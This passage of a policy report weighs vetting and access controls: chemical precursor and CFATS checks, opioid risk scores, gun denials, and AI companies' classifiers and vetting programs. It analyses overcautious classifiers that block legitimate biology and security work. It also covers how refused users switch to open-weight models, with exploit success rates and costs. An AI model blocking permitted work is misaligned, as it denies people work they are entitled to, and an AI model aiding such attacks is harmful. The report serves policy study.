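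Investigators disagreed about whether a better response to the warning could have prevented the attacks. A confidential US customs report, described in NewsinEnglish.no's *Attacks could have been prevented* (2011), suggested that better coordination between Norwegian customs and police could have done so. Norway's official commission found that better routines and a broader focus could have alerted the security police to Breivik, but said it had no basis for concluding that the police could or should have averted the attacks (NewsinEnglish.no, 2012).

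The commission's caution seems right. The US customs service was assessing its own program, and the importance of a legal purchase is much easier to see after the buyer has killed 77 people. In March, Breivik was one name among many customers with plausible reasons to buy, and how often such warnings are false depends on base rates. The supplier that reported Aldawsari also had an advantage over the Norwegian police because its staff dealt with him directly and could judge his answers.

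If the police had investigated the chemicals and seized them without arresting Breivik, they might have prevented only part of the harm, because he killed 69 of his victims on the island, nearly all with guns. The commission also criticised failures unrelated to vetting. Officials had not closed the street beside the government buildings, and the police could have stopped the shooting sooner.

### Thirteen matches among half a million people

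The legal authority for one of the largest US schemes for vetting people with access to dangerous chemicals expired in July 2023. The program, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), began in 2007 and required high-risk sites to meet 18 security standards and undergo inspections. *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, says that about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities were in the program when it expired.

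Some members of Congress had objected to the program's cost and its overlap with other rules. Senator Rand Paul called it a burden that kept new companies out of the industry. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* reports that an earlier GAO review compared the program with eight other federal programs and found some duplication with six.

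CFATS also checked workers and unescorted visitors against the government's terrorist watchlist, which companies can't search for themselves. The Department of Homeland Security says it vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 on the list, or roughly one in 38,000. The checks cost the government about $500,000 a year for some eight years, or around $300,000 per match, not counting what the companies spent.

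Whether this was good value depends on what those 13 people would have done with their access, which nobody knows. Someone on a watchlist may not be planning anything, and the check misses dangerous people the government has never heard of. The 13 matches also exclude anyone the checks may have deterred from applying for jobs at these sites.

The end of the program could have been a natural experiment, but officials told GAO that they had not assessed how the lapse affected security. The auditors wanted to examine the old inspection records, but the agency no longer kept them in a form reliable enough to use. The number of staff working on chemical security also fell from 214 to 52 between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years, so it would now be hard to separate the effect of the lapse from that of the cuts.

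Most of the remaining evidence is opinion and measures of activity. The officials, trade associations and six companies that GAO interviewed all considered the loss of watchlist checks the most serious consequence of the lapse. GAO recommended that the government offer the checks on a voluntary basis, but the department refused, citing legal, privacy and resource problems. Before the lapse, the department said facilities had increased their security measures by almost 60% under the program, according to Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire*. More fences and access controls probably make theft harder, but the figure doesn't show whether anyone had been trying to steal the chemicals.

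### How long it takes to detect an effect

The main problem, which better records would not have solved, is that there are too few attacks to show whether a law works. Suppose a country suffers a mass-casualty bombing once every five years on average, and a new law halves the rate to one every ten years. This would be an enormous success, but it would take many years to detect.

If attacks occur independently and at a steady average rate of one every five years, the chance of T years without an attack after a useless law is e^(−T/5). This falls below 5%, a common threshold for statistical significance, only after 15 years, so even a record with no attacks would take that long to become convincing. If the law had halved the risk, the chance of no attacks in 15 years would still be only e^(−15/10), or 22%. In the other 78% of cases, at least one bombing would occur, and researchers could not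 rule out that the law had done nothing.

A good study should have at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists. Here that would take about 97 years. The country would expect around 19 attacks in that time without the law and 10 with it, and researchers could call the result significant if they counted 12 or fewer. This still assumes that they know the original rate exactly. If they had to estimate it from the years before the law, they would need much longer:

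| Evidence | Years needed |
|---|---|
| No attacks at all after the law, old rate known | 15 |
| An 80% chance of detecting a halving, old rate known | 97 |
| The same, with the old rate estimated from an equally long period | About 180 before and 180 after |

Likewise, an attack soon after a law takes effect is weak evidence that the law failed. If the law halved the risk, the country would still have a 63% chance of at least one bombing in the first ten years.

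A short record can easily mislead, as the American case shows. Vehicle bombs struck the World Trade Center in 1993 and Oklahoma City in 1995, a rate of one major attack every five years for that decade. In 2018 the National Academies wrote that the country had not had another such attack since the 1990s. By then, the permit requirement in the Safe Explosives Act had been in force for 15 years, just long enough to pass the test above. But the quiet period began well before the Act. The 1990s may also have been an unusually bad decade, and counterterrorism expanded greatly after September 2001 in ways unrelated to explosives permits.

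Researchers could shorten the wait by combining data from several countries. Twenty countries with the same risk would produce 97 years' worth of data in about five years. The countries would need similar laws and the attacks would have to be independent, but terrorists often imitate each other. Counting minor explosions would also add data, but many of the people responsible are not planning mass murder and may use different materials. A fall in minor incidents therefore might not mean a lower risk of catastrophe.

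Authorities can also test the check directly. According to the National Academies, some in Europe have sent mystery shoppers to see whether sellers follow the rules. A few hundred such visits could give a direct estimate of how often a shop sells a restricted chemical to someone who shouldn't have it. However, the testers may be less resourceful than a real attacker, and the visits don't show what an attacker does after being refused.

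Governments still have to decide whether to regulate, and they often do so by calculating the break-even point, which is how much a rule must reduce risk to justify its cost. In a hypothetical example, a bombing does $5 billion of damage and happens once every five years, so the expected loss is $1 billion a year. A rule that costs $50 million a year is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by at least 5%. By the same method as before, detecting a 5% reduction would take about 12,000 years of data. The decision therefore depends almost entirely on expert judgement about whether the rule could plausibly have an effect that size. The National Academies committee urged the government to go beyond break-even analysis.

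### Methamphetamine as a better-measured case

Controls on methamphetamine ingredients resemble controls on explosives precursors, since both kinds of chemical have legitimate uses and most buyers are harmless. But methamphetamine has many regular users, and there are monthly records of its price, its purity and the hospital admissions it causes, so researchers can see what happened when governments restricted the ingredients.

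The largest disruption came in mid-1995, when US authorities cut off a supply of methamphetamine precursors to illegal producers. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions halved, and use among people under arrest fell by 55%, but they found no sign of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. The price returned to its old level within four months, and most of the other measures had nearly recovered within 18 months.

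The second intervention was closer to vetting. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted sales of cold medicines that people were using to make the drug. Shops had to limit how much each customer bought and keep the medicines out of reach, and most of these states also required customers to show identification and sign a logbook. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, used the different starting dates to estimate the effect with difference-in-differences:

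| Outcome | Estimated effect of the state rules |
|---|---|
| Illegal laboratories discovered | 36% fall |
| Production capacity within the state | About 26% fall |
| Price | No clear change |
| Purity | No fall, and possibly a small rise |
| Positive drug tests at work and in hospital | No clear change |
| Arrests for possession or sale | No clear change |

The evidence that the rules reduced the number of laboratories is convincing, because there was no sign of a fall in the year before each state's rules began. The true fall may be larger than the one measured, since some police forces used the logbooks to find people who bought the medicines repeatedly, which would have increased the share of laboratories they discovered. Fewer laboratories also meant less toxic waste. But the rules did not noticeably reduce use of the drug, apparently because supplies from outside the state replaced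 what local producers no longer made.

Much of the replacement came from Mexico. A later study by Freylejer and Orr estimated that the controls more than doubled the cost of making methamphetamine in the United States. Imports rose from around 60% of the market to between 75% and 85% near the southern border, and from 40% to between 60% and 75% in the areas furthest from it. Competition from imports prevented 62% to 83% of the price increase the controls would otherwise have caused.

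These figures come from Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, in *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, a 2025 review of 26 studies. Of the 37 interventions it covers, the review classes 14 as effective. Success depended partly on where in the supply chain the authorities acted:

| Target | Interventions | Effective |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesale trade | 10 | 5 |
| Retail sales | 25 | 7 |
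| Closure of a company diverting chemicals | 2 | 2 |

The numbers are small, and an intervention could count as effective if it reduced the number of laboratories but not drug use. Still, the pattern makes sense because large producers didn't buy their ingredients from pharmacies, so checking pharmacy customers could hardly affect them. Both company closures dealt with diversion by a supplier, which checks on retail customers would have missed. After the second closure, in Mexico in 2007, the share of Americans who had used methamphetamine in the past month fell by 45%, and some of the reduction lasted for years.

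The longest-lasting effect in the review followed a 2006 US rule on a chemical used to make cocaine. Past-year cocaine use fell by about a third and had hardly recovered seven or eight years later. Giommoni and colleagues want other researchers to confirm such a remarkable result. They suggest checking whether cocaine also became scarcer in other countries, as it should have if the rule disrupted production in South America, which supplies them all. Most studies in the review also follow a trend over time, which makes it hard to rule out other causes.

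Precursor controls can also change who supplies methamphetamine. After the Czech Republic limited sales of medicines used to make it in 2009, arrests did not fall, and neither did poisonings that needed hospital treatment. But organised crime and foreign suppliers became more involved in a market that small local producers had dominated, according to *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*. The controls removed amateurs more easily than professionals, and an explosives licence might do the same.

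Producers are still adapting. The UN drugs agency, UNODC, reports that traffickers relied increasingly on one family of precursors until 2021, then apparently went back to older ones in some countries as international controls caught up. *Temporary gains and permanent costs in methamphetamine precursor control* (Blemings and Cunningham, 2024) concludes that the controls were probably worth their cost at first, but that producers weakened them by adapting over the long run.

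Displacement should be weaker for lone attackers than it was for methamphetamine. Traffickers have a reason to rebuild a broken supply chain because they have thousands of paying customers, whereas nobody makes much money by finding new ingredients for one terrorist. But a bomber may need to succeed only once, while a drug producer needs fresh supplies every month. A control that blocked nine out of ten illicit purchases would badly disrupt a drug market but could still miss the one purchase that led to an attack.

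## Who is wrongly refused

Bombers are so rare among people who buy fertiliser that researchers can't easily tell whether a licence stops them. And when almost nobody who applies is malicious, most of the people a check turns away will be harmless, even if the check is fairly accurate.

### The arithmetic of rare misusers

Suppose 1,000,000 people apply for access to a capability and 100 of them are malicious. The check catches 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 2% of the rest:

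| | Malicious | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Refused | 90 | 19,998 | 20,088 |
| Approved | 10 | 979,902 | 979,912 |

Only about 1 refusal in 223 is correct. Even if the supplier caught all 100 malicious applicants, only 1 refusal in 201 would be correct. For half of all refusals to be correct, the supplier would have to cut its false refusals from 2% of honest applicants to about 0.009%, or one in 11,000.

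The share of refusals that are correct depends heavily on how many applicants are malicious. If 1% were, 31% of the same check's refusals would be correct. A program that helps people write exploits may well attract a larger share of malicious applicants than one that helps them read scientific papers, but outsiders can only guess at either share.

A check can be worthwhile even if most of the people it refuses are honest. This one refuses 222 honest people for every misuser it stops. That may be justified if the misuser might start a pandemic and each honest person loses a few weeks of work, but not if the misuser would have done little damage and the honest people lose a medicine they need.

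An appeal can rescue many of the honest applicants. Suppose anyone refused can send better evidence to a human reviewer, who approves 95% of the honest people who appeal and 10% of the malicious ones. The result depends on how many people bother:

| | No appeal | Difficult appeal (20% use it) | Easy appeal (80% use it) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest people still refused | 19,998 | 16,198 | 4,800 |
| Misusers still refused | 90 | 88 | 83 |
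| Correct refusals | 1 in 223 | 1 in 185 | 1 in 59 |

The easy appeal admits about 15,200 honest people who had been refused, along with 7 more misusers. The supplier has to read about 16,000 cases, which takes 8,000 hours at half an hour each. A supplier that wants to save money therefore has a reason to make appeals difficult, which would leave more honest people without access.

### Patients who lost their pain relief

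Patients who have taken opioids for years can suffer withdrawal, depression and anxiety if a doctor cuts their dose quickly. As concern about opioids grew, doctors began to reduce doses more often. Fenton, Agnoli and colleagues (2019), in *Trends and Rapidity of Dose Tapering Among Patients Prescribed Long-term Opioid Therapy*, followed about 100,000 insured patients and found that the share whose dose was falling rose from 10.5% in 2008 to 22.4% in 2017. Nearly one in five of the patients whose dose was falling had it cut at times by more than 10% a week.

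Agnoli and colleagues (2021) then looked at what happened to such patients. According to a summary by the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), they studied 113,618 people, a quarter of whom had their dose cut by at least 15%. Patients had 9.3 overdoses per 100 person-years after a cut, compared with 5.5 in periods without a cut. Mental health crises also became more common. Fenton, Magnan and colleagues (2022), in *Long-term Risk of Overdose or Mental Health Crisis After Opioid Dose Tapering*, compared 19,377 patients before and after their doses were reduced. In the second year after the reduction began, their rate of overdose or withdrawal was 57% higher than before it, and their rate of mental health crises was 52% higher.

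Doctors did not choose at random which of these patients got a lower dose. They may cut the dose because a patient is already in trouble, in which case some of the overdoses would have happened anyway. Other studies found less harm. *Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering or Abrupt Discontinuation vs No Dosage Change* covered almost 200,000 people and found only a small absolute increase in overdose or suicide after gradual cuts, and no significant difference after abrupt ones. If losing the drug were the main cause of harm, we would expect abrupt cuts to be worse.

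A Canadian study, *Discontinuation and tapering of prescribed opioids and risk of overdose*, found no link between gradual dose cuts and overdose in patients without an opioid addiction, and a lower risk in some patients with one. But about 70% of its patients took doses too low to qualify for Agnoli's study. *Association Between Opioid Dosage Tapering and Opioid Overdose* found that patients new to long-term, high-dose treatment had fewer overdoses if their doctors began reducing the dose within three months. Cutting doses therefore seems most dangerous for people who have taken a high dose for a long time, though the evidence isn't strong enough to be sure.

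It is also unclear how many of these cuts followed a search of a monitoring database. Mandates to check the databases spread during the same years, but some states and health systems also imposed strict dose limits after CDC issued a prescribing guideline in 2016. Monitoring certainly contributed in some cases. CDC has said that doctors dismissed patients from their practices because of what the database showed, according to KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication*. In Kentucky, most patients whose doctors stopped treating them with opioids after the mandate were not doctor shoppers.

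### Risk scores that outsiders can't inspect

Many doctors who check a PDMP now see scores as well as a list of prescriptions. Bamboo Health's NarxCare uses the list to calculate scores for narcotic, sedative and stimulant use, plus an overdose risk score from 0 to 999. In 2022 Elizabeth Amirault, a patient in Indiana, was waiting for a scan before a hip replacement. She says a nurse practitioner told her that her score was too high for him to give her any narcotics. She had seen several doctors and had several operations, which she believes raised her score.

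Oliva argues in *Dosing Discrimination* that this is a general problem. A score based on the number of prescribers, for example, may penalise someone whose illness requires several specialists. Oliva expects inflated scores for women and racial minorities with complex pain, for poor, uninsured and rural patients, and for people with disabilities or mental illness. This is an inference from the kinds of data such scores use, because Bamboo Health does not publish its formula.

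In one study, 20% of the patients who met a common definition of doctor and pharmacy shopping had cancer, according to *Paths Forward for Clinicians Amidst the Rise of Unregulated Clinical Decision Support* (Buonora, Axson and colleagues, 2023). The paper also examines the only study that Bamboo Health cited for its claim that NarxCare improves outcomes. That study compared NarxCare scores with patients' answers to a questionnaire about substance use, and reported a false positive rate of 17% and a false negative rate of 13%. Patients in severe pain and those who were widowed, retired or disabled were the most likely to have scores that were too high. The study did not test whether the scores predicted overdoses.

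Bamboo Health told KFF Health News that the scores should never replace a doctor's decision and that it keeps reviewing and validating its algorithm against current overdose trends. It did not answer questions about the overdose score's accuracy. *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* (McElfresh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that the company's marketing materials described the overdose score as a way of "raising awareness", but its user guides recommended particular actions for particular scores.

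McElfresh and colleagues found three public studies of the overdose score, all on patients from Ohio, Indiana and Michigan. The score predicted opioid-related outcomes to some extent, about as well as simpler warning signs did. Nobody had tested whether using it helped patients. The US Veterans Health Administration, by contrast, tested its own risk model on more than a million patients, then ran randomised evaluations of its use. Even that model worked less well for older, female and non-white veterans, but its developers had the data to discover this.

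In *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026) tried to get around the secrecy by rebuilding NarxCare from its technical specifications. Depending on the version, 1% to 32% of the patients their models flagged were correctly flagged, compared with a reported benchmark of 75%. The real system may do better than a reconstruction. The percentage correctly flagged also depends on how common the outcome is among the patients tested, for the same reason that so few refusals were correct in the invented example.

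A different score shows this effect in real patients. Epic, whose software many hospitals use for medical records, offers a model that predicts opioid addiction or overdose. *External validation of Epic’s risk of opioid abuse and overdose model* tested it on 704,764 primary care patients. These are the results after a year, as reported by Pain News Network's *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has ‘Too Many False Alarms’*:

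| | Overdose or addiction diagnosis | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 185 | 2,480 | 2,665 |
| Not flagged | 2,177 | 699,922 | 702,099 |

The model wrongly flagged only 0.35% of the patients who stayed well, compared with 2% in the invented example. Yet 13 out of 14 flags were wrong, and the model missed 92% of the patients who did have an overdose or a diagnosis. A flagged patient was still about 20 times as likely as the average patient to have one, so a flag could be a good reason to ask questions or offer help, but a poor one to refuse treatment.

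### Gun buyers denied by mistake

False refusals are better documented for gun checks because buyers can challenge a denial. According to the FBI's *National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS) Denials Report* (2024), the bureau denied 116,587 purchases in 2023 and received 22,615 challenges, or about 19 for every 100 denials. It overturned 6,263 denials, which is 28% of those challenged and about 5% of all denials.

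The true error rate is probably between 5% and 28%. Gun Owners of America's *FBI Admits It Is Often Wrong On Gun Related Background Check Denials* argues that the official count misses some errors because many people can't navigate the appeals process or afford a lawyer. That is a fair reason to think 5% is too low. But people who know they have a clean record have more reason to appeal than people who know they have a felony conviction, so 28% is probably too high for denials as a whole.

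Most of the overturned denials resulted from poor records. In 27% of cases, fingerprints showed that the buyer was not the person in the record. The system searches by name and descriptive details, so it can confuse two people who share them. Another 22% involved incomplete state records, which may show a charge without its final outcome. The FBI classed only about 8% as its own incorrect decisions. Buyers can reduce the risk of a mix-up by providing their optional Social Security number. Those who are repeatedly mistaken for someone else can also ask the FBI for a personal identification number to use in future purchases.

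In 2024 the number of challenges rose to 23,613 and the share of challenged denials that were overturned fell to 23%, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Firearm Due Process Protection Act of 2025* (2025). The committee's majority wants courts to hold a hearing within 30 days when a buyer sues over a denial. Its reasons are that the law gives buyers no way to enforce the FBI's 60-day deadline for responding to challenges and that a lawsuit can take months or years. Jamie Raskin, the committee's senior Democrat, did not oppose the bill but called it "a solution in search of a problem", since the FBI had told his staff that every challenger got a response within 60 days.

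Some wrongful denials stem from disagreement over the law, which better records can't fix. The Justice Department's inspector general (DOJ OIG) found that the FBI and ATF had disagreed for 15 years over who counts as a "fugitive from justice". Between 1999 and 2015, the FBI used its own reading to deny 49,448 purchases that ATF did not think it should have denied. Even so, the inspector general called the FBI's overall error rate "exceedingly low". The FBI denied about 1% of purchases from 2008 to 2014, so if between 5% and 28% of those denials were wrong, it wrongly denied roughly 5 to 30 of every 10,000 purchases.

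Gun checks get good results partly because they apply an easier test. A denial is correct if the law bars the buyer, even if the buyer would never have shot anyone. An AI company could get similarly good results by its own standard if it checked only whether applicants had the right documents. It would then count refusing an honest security tester who lacks a certificate as correct.

### Blocked requests

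AI companies can turn away honest users when a classifier blocks a request, usually without anyone having judged the person who sent it, or when a vetting program refuses an applicant. Better classifiers can fix the first problem without changing the second, so a fall in blocked requests doesn't measure how fairly a company treats applicants.

Anthropic reported in June that the safeguards on Fable 5 triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This average meant little for biologists, because the company had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked. Blocked requests fell back to a weaker model, which was at least milder than an outright refusal.

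In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules its biology classifier learns from, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. This cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, mainly helping people with everyday questions about health or coursework. Professional virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed restricted, so the people whose work the block affects most may have seen no reduction.

Anthropic said on its launch page for Fable 5.1 that the new cybersecurity safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives than before". Further down the page, it described this as around 60% fewer interventions per session for users of Claude Code, its programming tool. These are different measures, because an intervention can be correct. Part of the fall also came from Anthropic's decision to let Fable search for software vulnerabilities. This helps honest users, but it doesn't mean the classifier became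 60% better at telling permitted requests from forbidden ones.

Many researchers would count more false positives than Anthropic does. The Fable 5.1 system card, a technical report on the model's safety, defines a false positive as a use "the classifier is not intended to block", and Anthropic does intend to block dual-use biology. If a vaccine researcher's question about a virus is sent to the weaker model, it therefore doesn't count as a false positive, even though the researcher is a legitimate user who did not get the answer. The system card also says that the classifiers have a deliberate safety margin that blocks some benign requests, and that they are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

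Anthropic warns in its guide to the Cyber Verification Program that approved users may still have some permitted work blocked while the company refines its safeguards.

### Refused applicants and people who can't apply

No public figures show how many honest people Anthropic or OpenAI has refused, but the entry rules show who is likely to have trouble. The rules depend on an applicant's size, affiliation and country, none of which directly measures intent.

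Individuals can't get more than Defense Access from Anthropic. An independent tester with ten years of published discoveries is therefore ineligible for Red Team Access, while a recently hired employee of an accredited firm can use it. Organisations on Anthropic's Team plan, which small companies often choose, must also switch plans before they can apply for the higher tiers. Anthropic has a reasonable argument for these limits, since an organisation can supervise its staff and suffers if they misuse the model. But OpenAI accepts individuals for its most permissive cyber models, so the companies evidently disagree about whether excluding individuals is necessary.

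Anthropic's delays in reviewing Red Team applications also affect small firms more than large ones. A large company can probably wait for a late decision more easily than a firm whose only contract starts on Monday. Temporary Defense Access doesn't solve this, because it doesn't cover the offensive testing these firms applied to do.

**Affiliation.** In biology, the sponsoring institution can matter as much as the scientist. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a scheme for "select institutions" that already have a service agreement with the company. These institutions request an application through their account representative. OpenAI sensibly considers biosafety and security controls before granting access, but a small institute with excellent controls may have no agreement, and so no representative through whom its scientists can apply. OpenAI concedes that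 its ordinary safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

Limiting a launch to one country excludes foreign applicants before anyone has looked at their evidence. GPT-Rosalind was available only to qualified customers in the United States from April until September. The first users included Amgen, Moderna and the Allen Institute, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research*. A European vaccine company with equally good security had to wait almost five months. Anthropic also limited Mythos 5.1 to some US organisations at launch, and said it was working with the US government to admit more American and foreign partners. Starting with domestic customers may make it easier to verify institutions and comply with export rules.

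Even if the companies published a refusal rate, it would not include people in these groups. A researcher outside the United States who could not apply in May was never refused, and neither was someone who gave up after reading the list of required documents. Both belong in F, the harm from false refusals, along with applicants who are still waiting.

People Anthropic turns down can apply again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. This is quicker and cheaper than most gun appeals, and it may help many people who sent the wrong document. But it doesn't help people the rules exclude, and the guide describes no independent review. A gun buyer, by contrast, can find out the reason for a denial, expect a response within 60 days and take the government to court.

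### Whether the broad block was worth it

Anthropic defends its biology block on the grounds that a more precise classifier takes time to build. Waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed Fable 5's release by "weeks or months" for everyone who wanted the model for other work. The company also believed that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and that sophisticated attackers know how to disguise dangerous work as ordinary research.

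The argument is fairly convincing for the first two months. A biologist whose requests went to the weaker model was no worse off than if Anthropic had delayed Fable 5 for everyone, and could still use Fable 5 for other tasks. The August update came about eight weeks after launch, which fits the company's estimate of the delay. But the argument holds only if a narrower classifier wasn't available in June. If Anthropic could have allowed questions about symptoms and coursework from the start, it didn't have to choose between a broad block and a delay.

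An earlier release also does not justify keeping professional biology restricted months later. Whether the restriction is justified depends on how dangerous the capability is and whether vetting can admit legitimate scientists safely. Anthropic now lets life scientists apply for advanced capabilities in Mythos 5.2, so how many are approved and how long they wait matter more than further improvements to the public classifier.

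Anthropic could test its defence by running the June and August classifiers, and any versions in between, on the same requests and attempted jailbreaks. If an intermediate version was already as hard to fool as the one released in August, the broad block lasted longer than it needed to. For cybersecurity, the company could apply the old and new rules separately to show how much of the 60% fall came from better detection.

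Independent experts could also review a random sample of blocked requests, with names and confidential details removed, and judge whether the weaker model's answer was good enough. The results would need to show how often the system blocks each type of user, because an average over all sessions hides the few people it blocks constantly.

The companies could publish approvals, refusals and waiting times by country and by size and type of institution, and the share of refused applicants who succeed on a second attempt. A high success rate would suggest, as it does in gun appeals, that the first review turns away many honest people, though some misusers may also learn what to submit. These figures would not cover people who never applied, so someone would have to survey security testers and biologists about what stopped them.

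## What a refused AI user can do instead

Someone Anthropic or OpenAI turns away can still run an open-weight model, or reach the restricted model through a person who has access. The argument on Lawfare that open-weight models make restrictions futile depends on how capable those models are. Researchers have measured this fairly carefully for cybersecurity but know much less about biology.

### How far behind open-weight models are

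AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates that open-weight models trail closed models by four to seven months. AISI tested two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for the older closed models that performed most like them.

It used two kinds of test. The first was 70 tasks that each tested one skill, such as cryptography or attacking a website. On these, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The second was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not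 among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

AISI trusts the narrow tasks more because there are many more of them. But only eight of the 70 are at expert level, and vetting is mainly meant to restrict expert-level help. AISI also made no special effort to maximize the performance of the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

In October, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gave a second estimate for the research group Epoch AI. It combines scores from several cybersecurity tests into one index:

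| Source | Ability measured | Capability lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cybersecurity | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |

The two 2026 estimates for cybersecurity come from different tests, so they don't show that open-weight models fell further behind between July and October. The general lag has not been shrinking steadily. Epoch AI's findings page, *Open-weight models*, put the lag at about three months in October 2025.

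AISI's estimate compares release dates, so it gives the lag at its shortest. GLM-5.2 came out in June, a little over four months after Opus 4.6. In late July, just before the weights of the next strong open-weight model were due, the best model anyone could download still had only roughly the abilities of Opus 4.6, by then nearly six months old.

Public tests may also overstate the abilities of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and found that the public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also says that private tests may underrate Chinese models, because testers often use copies run by outside hosting companies, which may perform worse than the originals.

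### The jump in April

AISI warned that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the two closed models of April 2026. Those two models' improvement in cybersecurity was among the largest AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen tests and also concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in building exploits.

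Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gave an early indication in July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together. They switched off the outer safeguards on the American models, so the results compare an open-weight model with roughly what a vetted user might get. These figures are from UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026):

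| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the 32-step attack | 17 | 28.5 |
| Attempts that completed the whole attack | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 |
| Browser flaws turned into the most serious kind of exploit | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2, which reached step 11 on average, but much worse than the best closed models. A lag of a few months can therefore mean a large difference in ability if the closed models have just improved sharply.

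The difference matters less to an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success, about the same as a single attempt with one of the best closed models. The 10% is very uncertain, because one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network also had no defenders, and setting off alarms had no penalty. Nine failed attempts would probably give the attacker away at a well-defended bank, but someone who tries thousands of poorly defended small businesses can tolerate a high failure rate.

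GLM-5.3 followed in August, and it is harder to rank against closed models. Axios reported that in Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 did better than Anthropic's two-month-old Fable 5 at finding known flaws but worse at building exploits. Barry's index rates it level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier. If that is counted back from its release, GLM-5.3 was no better than the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues still compared it to Mythos Preview, because both can build complete exploits without human help.

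These judgements can all be right, since one model may be able to do something that another does more reliably. Tests by the security firm Irregular support this reading. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but GLM-5.3 failed every attempt at the other ten.

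### What a few months are worth

To judge how much a refused user loses, we need to turn the lag into a difference in ability. METR (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, reported in November that the length of task AI models can handle is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures a task by how long a skilled person would need for it, and looks for the length at which a model succeeds half the time. If open-weight models follow the same path some months later, then:

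ratio of task lengths = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, a lag of four to seven months means the best closed model would handle tasks about 2.2 to 3.9 times as long as the best open-weight model. METR found that public models can now handle tasks of up to 27 hours, so an open-weight model would handle tasks of up to about 7 to 12 hours.

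This is a rough guide, because METR's tasks are mostly general software work and hacking ability may grow faster or more slowly. Still, measuring the lag only in months can mislead, because the same lag leaves a refused user further behind when AI improves faster. If task lengths doubled only every seven months, a seven-month lag would mean a factor of 2 instead of 3.9.

The ratio also differs from r, the relative harm of a switcher in the formula for a gate's net benefit. Closed and open-weight models can both manage an attack that would take a skilled person one hour, so an attacker who switches loses almost nothing and r is close to 1. If the attack would take 20 hours, the closed model will usually succeed and the open-weight one will usually fail, so r could be well below one half. Vetting should therefore help most against the most demanding attacks, but only for a few months in each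 case. By the time an open-weight model can handle 20-hour attacks, closed models will be able to handle longer ones, which vetting can still make harder.

### Cheap to run, harder to set up

A refused user doesn't have to pay more. AISI calculated that one long run of the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. It also compared costs on the narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

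| Open-weight model | Cost per task | Similar closed model | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | Opus 4.6 | $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | Opus 4.5 | $12.50 |

AISI used the developers' advertised prices, and hosting companies may charge different amounts. But even the highest advertised price is trivial for a criminal who expects to steal thousands of dollars.

Setting up an attack can cost far more than running the model. In the experiments with Firefox fixes that users had not yet received, Ament and colleagues used GLM-5.3 to successfully attack all six versions of the browser released between September 17 and October 26. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took no more than 48 hours. But the whole project, including preliminary tests and building a realistic test environment, cost over $100,000, or about $17,000 per version. The researchers spent a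 similar amount on Google's Chrome browser and failed, though they warn that a stronger open-weight model or better instructions might succeed.

An organised gang could afford this, but a lone amateur probably could not. Each success after the first would be cheap. Neither would need their own chips. Ament and colleagues paid companies to run GLM-5.3 for them, and none of those companies' safeguards interrupted the work.

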